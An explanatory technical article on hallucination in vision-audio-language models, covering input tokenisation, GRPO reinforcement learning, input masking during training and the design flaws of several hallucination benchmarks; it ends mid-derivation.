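# Hallucination in vision-audio-language models and how masking evidence during reinforcement learning reduces it

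## How do models that see and hear work, and how does reinforcement learning train them?

Omni-modal models are language models that take in images or video, sound and text together and answer in text, and some can also answer in speech. People use them to describe pictures, answer questions about videos, translate speech and judge a speaker's mood. Like other language models, they sometimes make statements that their input does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. For example, in *Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026) hid the video from a model built to recognise emotions and asked whether the video showed a frown. The model answered yes and cited the angry tone of voice on the soundtrack.

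Developers now train many of these models with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the rule checks only the final answer, it does not penalize false statements the model makes before reaching a correct one. Since 2025, several groups have tried to fix this by hiding part of the image or sound during training and rewarding the model when its statements change as a result. Both the problem and this fix depend on how the model turns images and sound into numbers and how training assigns credit to individual words.

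### From pictures and sound to tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in its vocabulary has a vector, a long list of numbers, and the network computes only with these vectors. Pictures and sounds have no such vocabulary, so other components must convert them into vectors of the same length. *OmniSIFT* (2026), a paper on compressing such inputs, outlines the usual design. Images or video, sound, and text are different kinds of input, called modalities. Each modality except text has its own encoder, a network that extracts features from the raw signal. A projector, usually a much smaller network, then converts the features into vectors of the length the language model uses.

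The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes the model that Han and colleagues later used in their experiments. The model's vision encoder cuts an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and a small network merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token. An image of 560 by 560 pixels becomes 20 × 20 = 400 tokens. The model treats video as a series of such images, sampled at a varying rate.

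To process sound, the model first computes a spectrogram, which shows how much energy each of 128 frequency bands holds over time. The audio encoder condenses the spectrogram until each token represents about 40 milliseconds, so ten seconds of speech become about 250 tokens. The newer *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) uses one token for about 160 milliseconds, which reduces ten seconds to 62 or 63 tokens.

All these vectors then join the text in a single sequence. In the small open model that the *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) describes, the prompt contains placeholder tokens where the image or recording belongs, and the program overwrites their vectors with the projected ones. For video with sound, the model also needs to know which sights and sounds occur at the same time. Qwen2.5-Omni cuts the clip into two-second chunks, puts the visual tokens of each chunk before its audio tokens, and attaches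 a time index that advances every 40 milliseconds. *OmniEncoder* (2026) replaces the separate encoders with one that processes frames and sound jointly, but the language model still receives one sequence. A single Transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) reads the whole sequence, as *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes for Qwen2.5-Omni.

The Transformer combines the tokens through attention. At each position, it computes weights for the current and earlier positions, then takes a weighted average of their contents. The weights sum to one, so more weight on the text leaves less for the image and sound.

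### Writing the answer

The model writes its response one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, the program draws one token from this distribution and appends it to the sequence, and the network runs again. In reinforcement learning the model under training goes by the name of policy, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. If $x$ is the whole prompt (text, image and sound) and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the response, the probability of the response is

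$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

Models trained to reason usually write their reasoning before their answer. Han and colleagues require this order, with one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer.

The response so far, $y_{<t}$ in the formula, matters a good deal for hallucination. When the policy writes "frown", the probability of that word may come from the patches that show a face, from the words "her angry voice" two lines earlier, or from the language prior, which is what the model would expect from text alone. Xiao, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Escape the Language Prior* that the language prior can predict many tokens of a response well because they are only linguistic scaffolding, while a smaller number depend on the recording. Readers can't tell the two kinds of token apart from the text alone.

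### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Training starts from a model that can already do the task to some extent. In each round, the policy receives a prompt, such as a geometry question with a diagram, and samples several complete responses, called rollouts. A reward function scores each rollout. The parameters are then updated to make higher-scoring rollouts more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable.

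When a question has a known answer, the reward can be simple. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use a program that returns 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. Emotions are less clear-cut, so Han and colleagues give partial credit for overlap between the predicted and annotated emotion words, and add a point for correct format. In its basic form, neither reward depends on whether the reasoning describes the picture correctly.

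The standard algorithm for the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning in text. Older methods train a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO compares the rollouts with each other instead. For $G$ rollouts of one prompt, with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)},$$

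that is, how far its reward lies above or below the group's mean, in standard deviations. Take four rollouts, the number Han and colleagues use, of which one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the policy nothing. Larger groups make this less likely, and *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question.

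When only the final answer is rewarded, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. Suppose the one correct rollout above says "the woman frowns" when her face is neutral, then correctly concludes that she is angry. The words "frowns" and "angry" both get an advantage of +1.73. The resulting changes in probability still differ between tokens, as Xiao and colleagues note, but not because some tokens depend on the input and others do not. *DeepSeekMath* also tried having a separate model score each reasoning step, and found that this worked better than scoring only the outcome. But that model must be able to judge the steps, and to judge claims about a video it would have to perceive the video correctly.

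The advantage enters GRPO's objective, the quantity that training maximises, together with the ratio between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that sampled the rollouts:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

$$J_{\text{clip}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]$$

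Here $T_i$ is the length of rollout $i$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and their rollouts. Training pushes up the probability of each token in a rollout with a positive advantage and pushes it down in a rollout with a negative one. The objective averages over the tokens in each rollout and then over rollouts. The clip function limits how much any one batch of rollouts can change the policy, because there is no further gain from raising a token's probability above $1+\varepsilon$ times its old value when the advantage is positive, or from lowering it below $1-\varepsilon$ times that value when the advantage is negative.

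*DAPO* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models at large scale, shows that this limit restricts unlikely tokens far more than tokens the policy already favours. In its example, which uses the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. For a token with probability 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1.

### Entropy, KL divergence and the reference penalty

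Two measures of probability distributions come up constantly in this field. The entropy of a distribution $p$ over the vocabulary is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v).$$

Entropy is zero when the policy puts all its probability on one token, and it grows as the probability spreads. Two equally likely tokens give $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ (with natural logarithms), and a policy that gave equal probability to each of Qwen2.5-Omni's 151,643 regular tokens would have an entropy of about 11.9. Low entropy does not mean the model is right, since it can put nearly all its probability on "frown" when no one is frowning.

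The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The KL divergence of a distribution $p$ from a distribution $q$ is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The order matters. Suppose $p$ gives "frown" 0.9 and "smile" 0.1, and $q$ gives each of them 0.5. The divergence of $p$ from $q$ is about 0.37, while that of $q$ from $p$ is about 0.51. The divergence of $p$ from $q$ can grow without limit if $q$ gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under $p$.

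In its usual role the KL divergence is a brake. GRPO keeps a frozen copy of an earlier state of the model, the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and subtracts a penalty for moving away from it:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = J_{\text{clip}} - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

with the divergence averaged over the tokens of the rollouts. This reference penalty discourages the policy from collecting reward by drifting into odd or degenerate text. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO puts the penalty directly into the loss and leaves the rewards alone, so the advantages still reflect only how well the rollouts did. *DeepSeekMath* set the weight $\beta$ to 0.04, and Han and colleagues use the same value. Summing over the whole vocabulary at every position would be expensive, so *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence from the sampled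 token alone, as $r - \log r - 1$, where $r$ is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. This expression is never negative, and on average it equals the true divergence when the tokens come from the current policy.

DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) is the variant of GRPO that drops the reference penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. Dropping the penalty may make training less stable. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that the policy may then drift into incoherent or irrelevant output.

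The masking methods add a masked-input KL term, which measures how much the policy's predictions differ between full and masked input. Training increases this divergence rather than reducing it.

### Two meanings of "masking"

The word "masking" stands for two different operations in these papers, and some methods perform both.

One technique is to hide part of the input. Because an image enters the model as patches and a sound as short slices, a program can blank out some of them. The share it hides is called the mask ratio. Wang and colleagues illustrate their method with an image that has 60% of its patches hidden. Han and colleagues set 70% of either the video or the audio to zero, but not both. When the video is masked, the model has to base any claim about it mostly on something else.

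The other operation applies to the output. The mask is a list with one number for each token of the response, and training multiplies each token's contribution to the loss by its number, so a zero removes the token from the calculation. *DAPO* tests a mask that removes the loss of every response that reached the length limit. A mask can also take values other than 0 and 1. The "modality relevance mask" of Xiao and colleagues gives every token some weight, and gives more where the sound greatly changes how certain the model is of the next token.

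Wang and colleagues hide input and apply their extra term to the whole response. Han and colleagues also hide input but apply the term only to selected tokens. Xiao and colleagues withhold all audio from a reference copy of the model and set token weights by comparing the model with that copy.

The tokens that Han and colleagues select are evidence tokens, the ones that state what is visible or audible in the input. This sentence condenses one of their sample responses, with the visual evidence tokens in bold and the audio evidence tokens in italics:

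> **The woman is smiling and her posture is relaxed**, *her voice is calm and steady*, so she is probably happy.

The first clause should depend on the video and the second on the sound. The last clause is an inference that may legitimately draw on both, so it contains no evidence tokens. Han and colleagues split the reasoning at punctuation marks and keep each clause that resembles an annotated cue, a short description such as "furrowed brow" or "trembling voice". Because this selects whole clauses, words like "the" and "her" count as evidence tokens along with "smiling".

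## What counts as a hallucination, and how is it tested?

A hallucination is a statement about the input that the input does not support. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (Leng, Xing and colleagues, 2024) defines it similarly, as a discrepancy between the facts of the input and the text the model writes about it.

This definition excludes reasoning errors and false claims about the world outside the clip. Suppose a clip shows a woman with a neutral face complaining loudly about a late train, and she is angry. A model hallucinates if it writes "she is frowning". If it writes "her face is neutral and her voice is loud, so she is joking", it describes the clip correctly but makes a reasoning error. If it adds that trains in her country never run late, it makes a false claim that nobody could check against the clip. Researchers who study text-only models often call such claims hallucinations too,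 but tests of vision-audio-language models mostly compare statements with the picture or the sound.

The definition covers only what the model writes, so a description that omits the woman's clenched fists is incomplete but contains no hallucination. It also leaves the cause open, so a model that mistakes a squint for a frown hallucinates just as much as one that invents the frown. *OmniConfess* (Rong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that includes the cause, under which a model hallucinates when it relies on irrelevant evidence or makes too little use of relevant evidence. A model could therefore hallucinate even when its description is correct.

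### What models invent

Early work dealt mostly with models reporting objects that are absent from a still image, such as a chair in a room that has none. Models also misreport the attributes of real objects and the relations between them. *Generate, but Verify* (2025) describes MME-Hall, a set of questions about the existence, number, position and colour of objects. *H-POPE* (2024) likewise tests attributes as well as existence, since a model can correctly report a car but get its colour wrong.

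Models that also take in sound can make cross-modal errors. In one of Leng and colleagues' videos, a person plans a woodworking project with a hammer in view. The soundtrack contains only speech and birdsong, but models report hammering. Another video shows a village under dark clouds, with thunder on the soundtrack but no visible lightning, and models report that lightning is visible.

Other false claims come from the language prior, meaning the expectations a model learns from text. Leng and colleagues show models a video of finger skateboarding, in which someone wears shoes on their fingers, and ask whether the models saw shoes worn on feet. The models say yes because shoes are usually worn on feet, even though the video shows them on fingers.

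Leng and colleagues checked these explanations by gradually degrading the input. As they blurred the video with the hammer, the probability of the false "yes" fell and that of the correct "no" rose. Adding noise to the thunderstorm's soundtrack had the same effect on the claim about lightning. Blurring the skateboarding video had the opposite effect, because the model then had less visual evidence to counter its expectations. These case studies show that obscuring part of the input can weaken or strengthen a hallucination, depending on where the false claim comes from. Each covers a single video, so they don't establish how common each cause is.

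Some errors have a narrower source. If the captions in the training data often mention birdsong and trees together, a model may report trees when it only hears birds. Leng and colleagues measure this with a co-occurrence score. If $S_i$ is the set of captions that mention item $i$, the score of a sample is

$$\text{CoScore} = \sum_{i,j} \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i| + |S_j|},$$

summed over pairs of items in the sample. If 100 captions mention birdsong, 100 mention trees and 50 mention both, that pair contributes 50/200 = 0.25, where the most it could contribute is 0.5. The researchers collected 200 samples for each of three combinations (pictures with text, sound with text, and all three together) and tested three open models. Hallucinated answers went with higher scores. This is a correlation, and a stricter test would retrain a model on captions that no longer pair the two items.

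### True statements from the wrong source

In the introductory example, Han and colleagues hid the video, and the model still claimed that the video showed a frown. That claim was false of the input the model received. If the video were visible and the woman really were frowning, the same claim would be correct, even if the model made it because her voice was angry and would have made it whatever her face looked like.

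The sentence is true to the input, as anyone can confirm by watching the video, but it does not causally depend on the input, because a different face would not have changed it. Han and colleagues call this dependence faithfulness, although their definition also requires truth: a statement about a modality should be causally attributable to that modality and verifiable from it.

Whether a statement about a speaker's face depends on the video matters even when the statement is true. A model that infers a frown from an angry voice will be wrong about the next speaker who sounds angry but keeps a straight face. A reader may also treat the frown as evidence of anger separate from the voice, when the model inferred it from the voice. This matters most with sarcasm or hidden feeling, where people look at the face because they don't trust the tone.

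Dependence on the video is not enough on its own either, because a claim can depend on the video and still be false. For example, a model that mistakes a squint for a frown will stop reporting a frown when the face is hidden.

One could object that the dependence standard forbids sensible inferences from one modality to another. Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani (2026), in *MoD-DPO*, point out that barking can help confirm that a dog is in the picture. They therefore train models to ignore changes in the modality a question is not about, but less strongly than they train them to respond to the relevant one. Much of the disagreement is about wording. "There is probably a dog nearby" is a fair inference from barking, but "the video shows a dog" is a report about the picture and should be based on the picture.

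Dependence is also harder to measure than truth. One can check truth by comparing the sentence with the clip, but checking dependence requires changing the clip and running the model again, and even then the result can mislead. Suppose the policy gives the word "frown" a probability of 0.9 with the full clip, 0.8 without the video and 0.8 without the sound. Either modality is enough to support the claim, so removing one changes the probability little, although the model may well have used both.

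### Questions about objects in pictures

Early tests such as CHAIR let a model describe an image freely and then checked the description for objects that weren't in the image. *H-POPE* calls this approach unstable because the result depends on the wording of the instruction and the length of the caption. A shorter caption gives the model fewer chances to mention an object that isn't in the image.

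*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) replaced free description with POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, which consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" According to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025), POPE usually uses 500 images from each of three collections. Each image has three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. This set of six is repeated for three ways of choosing the absent objects, for a total of 500 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 27,000 questions.

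The choice of absent objects determines how hard the test is. They can be chosen at random, from objects common in the collection, or from objects that often appear with those in the image. For a photo of a plate alone, the last method might produce a question about a fork, and a model that relies on co-occurrence will wrongly answer yes.

Half the right answers are "yes", so a model that always gives the same answer has an accuracy of only 50%. If that answer is "yes", its precision (the share of its "yes" answers that are right) is also 50%, and its recall (the share of present objects it confirms) is 100%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 67%. That can look respectable, so it is worth also reporting the share of "yes" answers, as the original POPE results do.

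POPE is still in use. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses it alongside a new question set built from the Pascal VOC photo collection. The new set asks about one present object and three absent ones for each image, so a model that always says "no" would be right 75% of the time.

POPE can detect when a model is wrong about whether an object is in a picture, but only if the model is asked about that object. It can't detect what the model makes up unprompted during its reasoning, and it includes no audio.

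### Questions about video and sound

*AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024) tests for cross-modal hallucination using 2,136 videos, 1,030 of which have a soundtrack taken from another video. GPT-4 used captions and automatic image tags to sort the contents of each video into things that are visible and audible, visible but silent, or audible but out of view. Human annotators then corrected the results.

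The benchmark has 5,302 yes/no questions, half with the answer "yes". Of these, 1,136 ask whether something is visible in the video, 2,290 ask whether an object is making a sound, and 1,876 ask whether the video and soundtrack match. In a separate task, the model describes the video and soundtrack, and may make false claims that no question suggested.

The visibility questions are always about things that can be heard, so a model that only listened would answer "yes" every time and score 50%. The sound questions are about objects that can be seen, so a model that only looked would also score 50%. A single correct "yes" doesn't show which modality the model used, but relying on the wrong one lowers its score over the whole set.

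Leng and colleagues' benchmark, CMM, has 1,200 samples and 2,400 questions, spread evenly over six suspected causes of hallucination. Three are the dominance of vision, sound or language, and the other three are the combinations in their co-occurrence study. Each sample has one question about something present and one about something absent. Perception accuracy is the share of right answers when the answer is "yes", and hallucination resistance is the share of right answers when it is "no". A model that always answers "no" scores 0% on perception accuracy and 100% on hallucination resistance.

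To test whether language dominates a model's answers, the researchers looked for videos that contradict common sense, such as one with a black banana. They asked whether the video shows a black banana (correct answer "yes") and whether it shows a yellow one (correct answer "no"). A model that relies on its language prior, the expectations it learned from text, gets both wrong.

Chaubey and colleagues tested several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on both benchmarks. All scores are percentages, and the AVHBench columns give accuracy.

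| Model | AVHBench: is it visible? | AVHBench: is it making a sound? | AVHBench: do video and sound match? | CMM: perception accuracy | CMM: hallucination resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 | 67.2 | 54.0 | 46.9 | 72.2 | 57.1 |
| OmniVinci | 61.4 | 58.6 | 54.3 | 89.2 | 69.4 |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 79.2 | 75.1 | 52.9 | 71.7 | 81.1 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 83.4 | 74.5 | 54.3 | 85.6 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 84.2 | 77.4 | 54.7 | 86.4 | 84.6 |
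| Qwen3-Omni | 83.5 | 76.5 | 58.5 | 95.0 | 75.3 |

Every model does worse on questions about sounds than on questions about sights, and a breakdown for Qwen2.5-Omni suggests why. The model appears to have correctly confirmed 95% of the sounds that were present, but also to have reported a sound from about 40% of the objects that were visible and silent. It reported seeing only about 8% of the things that were audible and out of view. These figures depend on Chaubey and colleagues using "precision" and "recall" as Kim and colleagues do, for the share of right answers on "yes" questions and on "no" questions. That seems likely, since the accuracies they report are the averages of the two. On CMM, hallucination resistance is also lower where vision is dominant (67.7%) than where sound is (80.7%).

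The two Qwen models also show why a single accuracy score is not enough. The newer Qwen3-Omni confirms more of what is present than Qwen2.5-Omni but rejects fewer false suggestions, so both average about 85% over the two kinds of question. Qwen3-Omni may simply say "yes" more readily. On the matching questions, Qwen2.5-Omni called most pairs mismatched, recognising about 10% of the matching pairs and nearly all the mismatched ones, while Qwen3-Omni called most pairs matching, recognising 98% of the matching pairs and 19% of the mismatched ones. Their overall accuracies on these questions were still similar, at 55% and 59%.

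Rong and colleagues use a harder selection of CMM questions, so their scores are not comparable with those in the table. On their selection, Qwen2.5-Omni's recall is 51 points higher on "yes" questions than on "no" questions. On the full set, the gap is under 2 points. A model can therefore be balanced on the whole benchmark but strongly biased towards "yes" on the difficult questions.

### Muted and altered soundtracks

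Researchers can create clips in which sight and sound disagree instead of looking for them. In *When Eyes and Ears Disagree*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took 39 videos in which several instruments play and silenced one instrument at a time. They told the model that the audio was damaged and some instrument was muted, then asked questions such as "Is there a cello sound?" The right answer to all 73 questions is "no".

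Qwen2.5-Omni answered 9.6% of the 73 questions correctly, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 29%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best, 68.5%. Ye and colleagues write that visually guided thinking still affected about 38% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses (28 of 73), while their table shows false "yes" answers in 31.5% (23 of 73). The two figures may count different things, because a response can go wrong in its reasoning and still end in "no". With so few questions, each percentage also has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points.

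In a separate test, the same group replaced the entire soundtrack of 20 videos with wind, birdsong, rain, an electric drill or thunder, and asked models to describe what they saw and heard. Another AI model rated the descriptions from 0 to 5. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 4.3 for what it saw and 1.0 for what it heard, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.7 and 2.8. In one example with birdsong on the soundtrack, Qwen2.5-Omni mentioned birds but also reported music from the guitar and keyboard in the picture. This test can catch inventions that a yes/no question would miss, but it depends on the rating model's judgement.

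Ye and colleagues propose RL-CoMM as a remedy. A separate audio model describes the sound, and GRPO rewards the policy when its own reasoning about the sound matches that description and its answer is correct. A further training stage then increases the policy's confidence in its answers.

The muted-instrument test measures dependence on sound more directly than AVHBench, because the picture stays the same while the sound changes. But the correct answer to every question is "no", so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, without using the audio.

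### MEP-Bench

Han and colleagues' benchmark for emotion models, MEP-Bench, has the same weakness, which matters more here because the benchmark provides their main evidence on faithfulness. The researchers chose 300 cue-rich samples from OV-MERD, a collection of clips with human descriptions of the emotional cues. The benchmark measures utilization and faithfulness separately.

Utilization is the share of the available cues that the model's reasoning mentions. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, breaks both the human description and the tested model's reasoning into short cues. An embedding model then turns every cue into a vector, so that phrases with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The test compares vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A human cue counts as recalled if its similarity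 to at least one of the model's cues exceeds 0.6:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{number of human cues } c \text{ with } \max_g \cos(c, g) > 0.6}{\text{number of human cues}},$$

where $g$ runs over the cues in the model's reasoning.

In one clip, a woman asks whether this isn't just dating. The human description lists nine cues, including a slight smile, pursed lips and a soft, steady tone. AffectGPT-R1, an emotion model already trained with reinforcement learning, mentioned none of them. It described a tense, trembling voice and included "anxious" in its answer. Han and colleagues' model mentioned the smile, a calm and steady tone, a relaxed posture and a pleasant environment. The researchers list all four as retrieved evidence, although the human description doesn't mention posture or surroundings.

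Recall does not penalize extra cues, so a model could raise its score by listing every cue that similar clips tend to contain. A cue also counts as recalled regardless of how the model arrived at it, so a frown that annotators saw counts even if the model predicted it from the voice. HumanOmni-V2, which had been trained on OV-MERD, recalled 80% of the cues but answered fewer than half the faithfulness questions correctly.

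The faithfulness part has 500 questions about video and 500 about audio. The researchers pick samples in which sight and sound usually go together, mask one, and ask about the evidence they masked. With the video masked, a question might be "Does the video show a frown?" Answering "yes" counts as a hallucination because the video no longer shows a frown, even though the soundtrack still suggests one. Answering "no" or refusing to answer counts as correct.

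In one example, the researchers masked the sound and asked AffectGPT-R1 whether the audio contained a hint of crying. The model answered yes and cited the woman's expression and body language, a direct sign that its claim about the sound came from the picture. The models that Han and colleagues compare with their own got only 26 to 38% of the audio questions right, well below the 50% expected from guessing. These models evidently tend to answer "yes" when the remaining modality makes that answer plausible.

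The problem is that the correct answer to every question is "no". The paper's main text and appendices describe no control questions with the answer "yes", and all four printed examples have the answer "no". A model that always answered "no" would get a perfect score on both halves. More realistically, training might make a model somewhat less likely to answer "yes" to any question, which would raise its score even if it hadn't learned to tell a masked video from an intact one.

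POPE, AVHBench and CMM all guard against this with balanced answers. MEP-Bench could do so by asking the same questions again with nothing masked, for cues that the annotators confirmed. The quantity of interest would then be

$$\Delta = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{full input}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{masked input}).$$

A model that always answers "yes" or always answers "no" has $\Delta = 0$. A model that confirms 90% of the cues with the full input and 30% with masked input has $\Delta = 0.6$.

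The first step would be to establish which cues were in the original clips, and the printed examples leave this unclear. One question is whether the video shows a girl opening her mouth wide. Han and colleagues comment that her real expression is restrained and neutral, so "no" might be right even with the full video. Another question is whether the audio contains high volume. Both tested models' reasoning about that clip mentions screaming or shouting, so "no" is probably right only because the sound is missing.

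The description of the test gives no mask ratio, and if part of the video stayed visible, some "yes" answers could be correct. The researchers' training method also sets parts of the input to zero, so their model was trained on damaged input, while the others may not have been. Their model does not refuse everything, since it scores about 51% on the audio questions, but without controls it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement comes from being more likely to say "no" in general.

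## Does reinforcement learning make models hallucinate more, and why?

Models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning often make more mistakes about what a picture shows than the models they started from. It is hard to tell whether reinforcement learning causes this, because many of these models first learned to imitate written reasoning, and most write longer responses. In the available comparisons, emotion models that process both video and sound show no general rise in hallucination after reinforcement learning.

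### Reasoning models and the models they started from

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the models they were trained from, all 3- or 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of vision-language models without audio input. The five benchmarks mostly test whether a model perceives an image correctly: MMVP, MMEval-Pro, VMCBench, Bingo and MMHAL. At both sizes, every reasoning model did worse overall than the model it was trained from. The main text charts the gaps without printing their values, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

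In one example of these errors, a reasoning model counted three people in a picture of four. In another, the model neglected what it had seen early on and reasoned from general expectations to a wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues treat a lower score on these benchmarks as a higher rate of hallucination, although some wrong answers may be reasoning errors. They also built a benchmark, RH-Bench, in which GPT-4o rates answers to open-ended perception questions from 0 to 6. Any answer rated below 3 counts as a hallucination, so a merely vague or incomplete answer might count too.

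### Imitation, length and training data

Some developers apply reinforcement learning directly to a vision-language model. Others first use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce written examples of reasoning token by token. On four perception benchmarks, Liu and colleagues found that the starting models did best, models trained with reinforcement learning alone came next, and models trained with both methods did worst. Supervised fine-tuning can't explain the whole drop, since models trained without it also lost accuracy.

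However, this compares finished models from different developers, who trained them on different data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results are observational, with no controlled retraining. Their results on RH-Bench, which has 500 perception questions and 500 reasoning questions, show how much the models differ at once. Accuracies are percentages, and length is the average number of tokens in responses to the perception questions.

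| Model | Training | Perception accuracy | Length | Reasoning accuracy | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-R1-3B | RL | 48.7 | 122 | 43.8 | 0.46 |
| Ocean-R1-3B | RL | 52.8 | 131 | 45.6 | 0.53 |
| Curr-ReFT-3B | Imitation, then RL | 50.6 | 134 | 42.5 | 0.47 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | RL | 63.3 | 110 | 50.4 | 0.52 |
| MM-Eureka-7B | RL | 62.0 | 140 | 54.0 | 0.55 |
| MM-R1-7B | RL | 60.3 | 140 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
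| Ocean-R1-7B | RL | 62.3 | 90 | 51.8 | 0.63 |
| R1-OneVision-7B | Imitation, then RL | 55.7 | 163 | 44.2 | 0.46 |
| OpenVLThinker-7B | Imitation, then RL | 59.2 | 188 | 48.9 | 0.54 |

Among the larger models, the four trained with reinforcement learning alone average 62.0% on perception, and the two also trained by imitation average 57.5%. But those two write longer responses, about 175 tokens on average, versus 120. There is no such gap among the smaller models, where Curr-ReFT scores between the two models trained without imitation.

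The amount of training data also varies, with no obvious relation to accuracy. R1-OneVision was trained on about 157,000 examples, the most in the table, and has the lowest perception accuracy of the larger models. MM-R1 was trained on only 6,000 mathematical examples and did better on both kinds of question.

The last column, RH-AUC, measures how well a model balances reasoning and perception as its reasoning gets longer. The researchers measure reasoning and perception accuracy at several lengths, rescale each to run from 0 to 1, plot perception against reasoning, and take the area under the curve. A high value means that perception accuracy falls little at the lengths where reasoning accuracy is highest. Because of the rescaling, RH-AUC is a poor measure of absolute accuracy. ThinkLite-VL has the highest perception accuracy in the table, but its RH-AUC is lower than that of every other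 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning alone.

Liu and colleagues also changed the length of reasoning within a single model. They set a limit on the number of tokens, or appended the word "Wait" to make the model continue after it had stopped. In a third method, called steering, they compared the model's internal state during long and short reasoning and added a multiple of the difference at every layer:

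$$S'_\ell = S_\ell + \alpha\,\big(\bar S_\ell^{\text{long}} - \bar S_\ell^{\text{short}}\big).$$

Here $S_\ell$ is the state at layer $\ell$, the bars denote averages over many responses, and $\alpha$ runs from −0.15 to 0.15. A higher $\alpha$ makes the reasoning longer.

The researchers tested five models on six benchmarks. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy typically rose at first and then fell. Mathematical questions benefited from longer reasoning than perception questions did. When the researchers kept the reasoning format but left it empty, accuracy fell on both kinds of question. Some reasoning therefore helps these models perceive, but too much makes their perception worse.

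This experiment holds training fixed, so it separates the effect of length from that of training. Steering could itself cause damage by altering the model's internal state, but the researchers report the same trend across their methods. The experiment does not show whether reinforcement learning harms perception when length stays the same. One way to test this would be to train copies of one model on the same questions, by imitation, reinforcement learning or both, and compare responses of similar length.

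### How a right answer reinforces a false description

The reward itself provides a reason to expect some hallucinations to become more common. Take again the woman who complains loudly about a late train with a neutral face. She is angry, and the reward is 1 for the answer "angry" and 0 for anything else. Suppose the policy samples four rollouts:

| Rollout | Statement about her face | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
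|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "She frowns" (false) | Angry | 1 | +1 |
| B | "Her face is neutral" (true) | Angry | 1 | +1 |
| C | "Her face is neutral" (true) | Joking | 0 | −1 |
| D | "She smiles" (false) | Joking | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. Since all tokens in a rollout share its advantage, GRPO makes everything in rollout A more likely, including the invented frown. It makes the invented smile in D less likely. B makes the true statement about the neutral face more likely and C makes it less likely, so the two effects roughly cancel.

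A short calculation extends this to groups of any size. Let $p$ be the share of all rollouts in the group that are right, and $q$ the share that are right among the rollouts containing a particular claim. With rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A right rollout has an advantage of $(1-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and a wrong one has $-p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The average advantage of the rollouts that contain the claim is then

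$$\bar A_{\text{claim}} = \frac{q(1-p) - (1-q)p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{q-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

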